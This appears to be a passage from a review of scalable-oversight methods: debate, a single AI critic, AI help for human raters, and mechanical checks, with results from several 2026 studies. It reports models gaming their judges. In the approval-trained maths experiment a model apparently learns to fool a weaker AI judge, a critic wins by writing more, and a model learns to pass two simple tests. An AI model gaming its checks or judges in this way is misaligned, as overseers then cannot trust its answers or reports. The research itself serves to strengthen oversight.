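Rahman and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which debaters could quote from a text hidden from non-expert judges. The judges reached up to 88% accuracy on reading questions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can also see the text. Debate may therefore work partly by showing judges the relevant passage.

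More recent results are weaker. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology. They chose 507 participants, spread across five experimental conditions, so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate condition but did not change significantly with a single adviser.

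Judges had two options, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The percentages imply that this condition had 92 judges, so the 95% interval for their final accuracy is roughly 47% to 68%. Another group read a debate before discussing it and reached 63.0% accuracy. The two groups combined did clearly better than guessing, but judges were still wrong almost four times in ten.

Adding up the judges' votes after a debate, weighted by their confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, showing raters two opposing AI arguments in a one-round debate also produced no gain, perhaps because the raters ignored the arguments.

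### Using a single critic

A full debate may be unnecessary. Elasky and colleagues had one AI answer coding and logic problems, a second criticise the answer, and a weaker AI judge decide whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing.

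Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. When the critic didn't help, the judge tended to summarise its objections without testing them. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and people may respond differently from AI judges.

Critics can also limit the damage from training a model on approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve maths problems, using only a weaker AI judge's approval as the reward. Without a critic, approval kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall, as we would expect if the model was learning to fool the judge. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one.

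But the critic was also trying to win the judge's approval. When Kenton and colleagues did not limit how much it could write, it won almost every time by writing more. A limit of up to 150 words solved this but prevented some useful explanations. The experiment had no human judges, so it doesn't show that a critic would protect people from the persuasive wrong answers that Wen and colleagues observed.

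### When the assistant is wrong

An AI assistant can raise a rater's average accuracy but make the rater less useful. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements collected from 416 people on tasks such as spotting false statements and unsafe plans. One form of help showed raters up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason.

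The most common answer among three raters was correct 62.5% of the time without help and 61.7% with it. Help lowered accuracy from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet had answered wrongly and raised it by 7.3 points on those Sonnet had answered correctly. A second form of help, using Gemini, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but produced a similar fall on the questions Gemini got wrong.

Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change. But the pattern matches the experiment by Irons and colleagues. It matters because a supervisor's main job is to catch the AI's mistakes, and a rater who adopts the assistant's answer will miss any mistake in it.

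Asking people to decide before they see the advice can reduce this over-reliance, according to research reviewed in *Human-AI Complementarity*, but it does not eliminate it. In a study by Rahman and colleagues, judges recorded a verdict before seeing the advice. When they started out right and a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49% of their final verdicts were still right.

Another approach is to collect answers from people and AI separately and choose between them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. Using human votes for the sentences it was unsure about raised accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the voters also saw quoted evidence.

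This depends on knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and ways of pairing people with models. Even with the best selection rule for each, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources used alone. A perfect rule for choosing between Sonnet and unaided people could have reached 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone, so people were often right when Sonnet was wrong. The selection rules usually failed to identify those cases.

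### Checking the answer mechanically

Computers can check some claims in ways that a polished explanation cannot influence. To check a program, a computer can run it on a set of inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. To check a proof, someone first writes it in a formal language, and software then verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

Kenton and colleagues also trained their maths model using a program that checked its final answers against an answer key. The model's best accuracy with this method was 77.3%, higher than when it was trained using the AI judge, with or without a critic.

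A mechanical check covers only what someone has specified, such as the two simple tests that Wen and colleagues' model learned to pass. An answer key can't expose bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number. A proof checker can confirm a proof about whole numbers, but a person has to notice if the original claim was about all numbers.

Contested facts often have no such test. Whether electric buses are "safer" than diesel ones depends on what we count (fires, injuries or deaths) and whether we count per bus or per mile. A program can calculate the rate once someone has chosen a measure, but the disagreement may be about which measure to use.

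Forecasts can't be checked until the outcome is known. Even then, one outcome doesn't show whether "70% likely" was right, although a long record can show whether events given that forecast happen about 70% of the time. Whether advice is good depends on what the person wants and on what would have happened if they had acted differently, which nobody can observe. Kenton and colleagues also list summaries of long documents, open-ended research and subjective trade-offs as tasks without a ready answer key.

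Some of these answers still contain parts that people or programs can check. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI systems work together to reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a procedure that accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is at most 30% for each check, whatever happened in the earlier ones, a false claim has at most a 2.7% chance of passing three checks. This condition is hard to meet because an AI system's answers can steer the rater towards easier questions.

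### Cost, speed and the errors each method catches

| Method | Cost | Speed | Errors it is good at catching | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the cited passage | Low | About half a minute per answer in Irons and colleagues' study | Claims that conflict with their source | Mistakes in the source itself, or missing context |
| Audit a random sample | High per item, but only for the sample | Usually after the ratings are in | Mistakes that most raters share | Wrong notes outside the sample |
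| Debate or an AI critic | AI use and more of the rater's time | About 11 minutes for Rahman and colleagues' debates | Weak reasoning and omitted evidence | Flaws the critic misses or the judge doesn't understand |
| Mechanical check | Often high to set up, then low | Often seconds | Failed tests, wrong sums and invalid proofs | Anything the test doesn't cover |

For the bus note, a program could search the fire service's page for the number eleven in a few seconds. If it found nothing, a rater could look at the page's table and confirm that the table doesn't list engine types. That would show that the page doesn't support the note, but somebody would still need other data to judge whether the note was true. A critic with web access might find those data, but the rater would then have to check the critic's source too.

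An audit would probably come too late for this note, but it could show whether the other methods work. A platform could show the cited passage to raters for a random half of its notes and have experts check approved and rejected notes from both halves. The sample size suggested earlier for comparing AI and human notes, about 750 approved notes of each kind, would suit this test too. Checking the rejected notes would show whether seeing the passage helped raters tell true notes from false ones or only made them stricter.
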